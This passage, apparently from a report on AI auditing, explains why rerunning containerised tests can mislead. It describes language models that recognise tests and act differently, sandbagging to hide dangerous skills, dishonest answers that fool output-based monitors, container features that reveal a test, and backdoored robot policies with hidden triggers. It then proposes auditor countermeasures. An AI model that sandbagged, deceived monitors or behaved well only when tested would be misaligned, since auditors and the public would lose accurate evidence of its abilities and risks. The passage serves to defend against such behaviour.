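Ten more clean reruns would leave the probability at 2.1%, because a test with this fault would come out clean every time. A clean result from a separately written test, with its own independent 5% chance of such a fault, would lower it to about 0.1%. In practice, the improvement would be smaller because two teams often make the same mistakes. Still, an auditor who can do more work after a successful rerun should usually run a different test.

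A test can also mislead because the system behaves differently during testing. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this as the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution only while it ran. Laboratories could repeat the test and get an acceptable result every time, even though the cars polluted far more on the road.

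A language model can behave this way without anyone deliberately programming it to. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which concludes that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A model might behave more cautiously when it recognises a safety test. It might also sandbag, deliberately performing below its ability so that a test for dangerous skills finds none. Vishwarupe and colleagues also cite an experiment by Panfilov and others in which leading models gave dishonest answers that fooled every output-based monitor tested. If the scorer in a container is such a monitor, a rerun can reproduce the wrong score.

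Containers could make a test easier for the model to detect. Each run has the same folder names and artificial documents, and no internet connection. These features help the auditor repeat the run, but they may also distinguish the container from a customer's computer, which would have old emails and half-finished files.

Robots can have a similar problem even if they cannot recognise a test. Singh and colleagues describe research on robot policies with a backdoor, which perform normally until a trigger appears and then act differently. If the trigger is an object that never occurs in the simulator, the policy can pass any number of new episodes there. An attacker who tampered with the training data could have planted the backdoor without the developer's knowledge.

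An auditor who suspects test recognition can change details that should not matter, such as file names, the wording of instructions or the appearance of the room, and see whether the behaviour changes. She can also compare the test logs with records from real use. Brundage and colleagues propose that AAL-2 auditors use access to the model's internals to look for sandbagging, since the internals may reveal something that the answers do not. These checks depart from the fixed protocol, so the auditor should first run the protocol unchanged to check the developer's report, then run the variations as separate tests. The finding should include both results, for example that the robot passes the original test but fails when the floor is a different colour.
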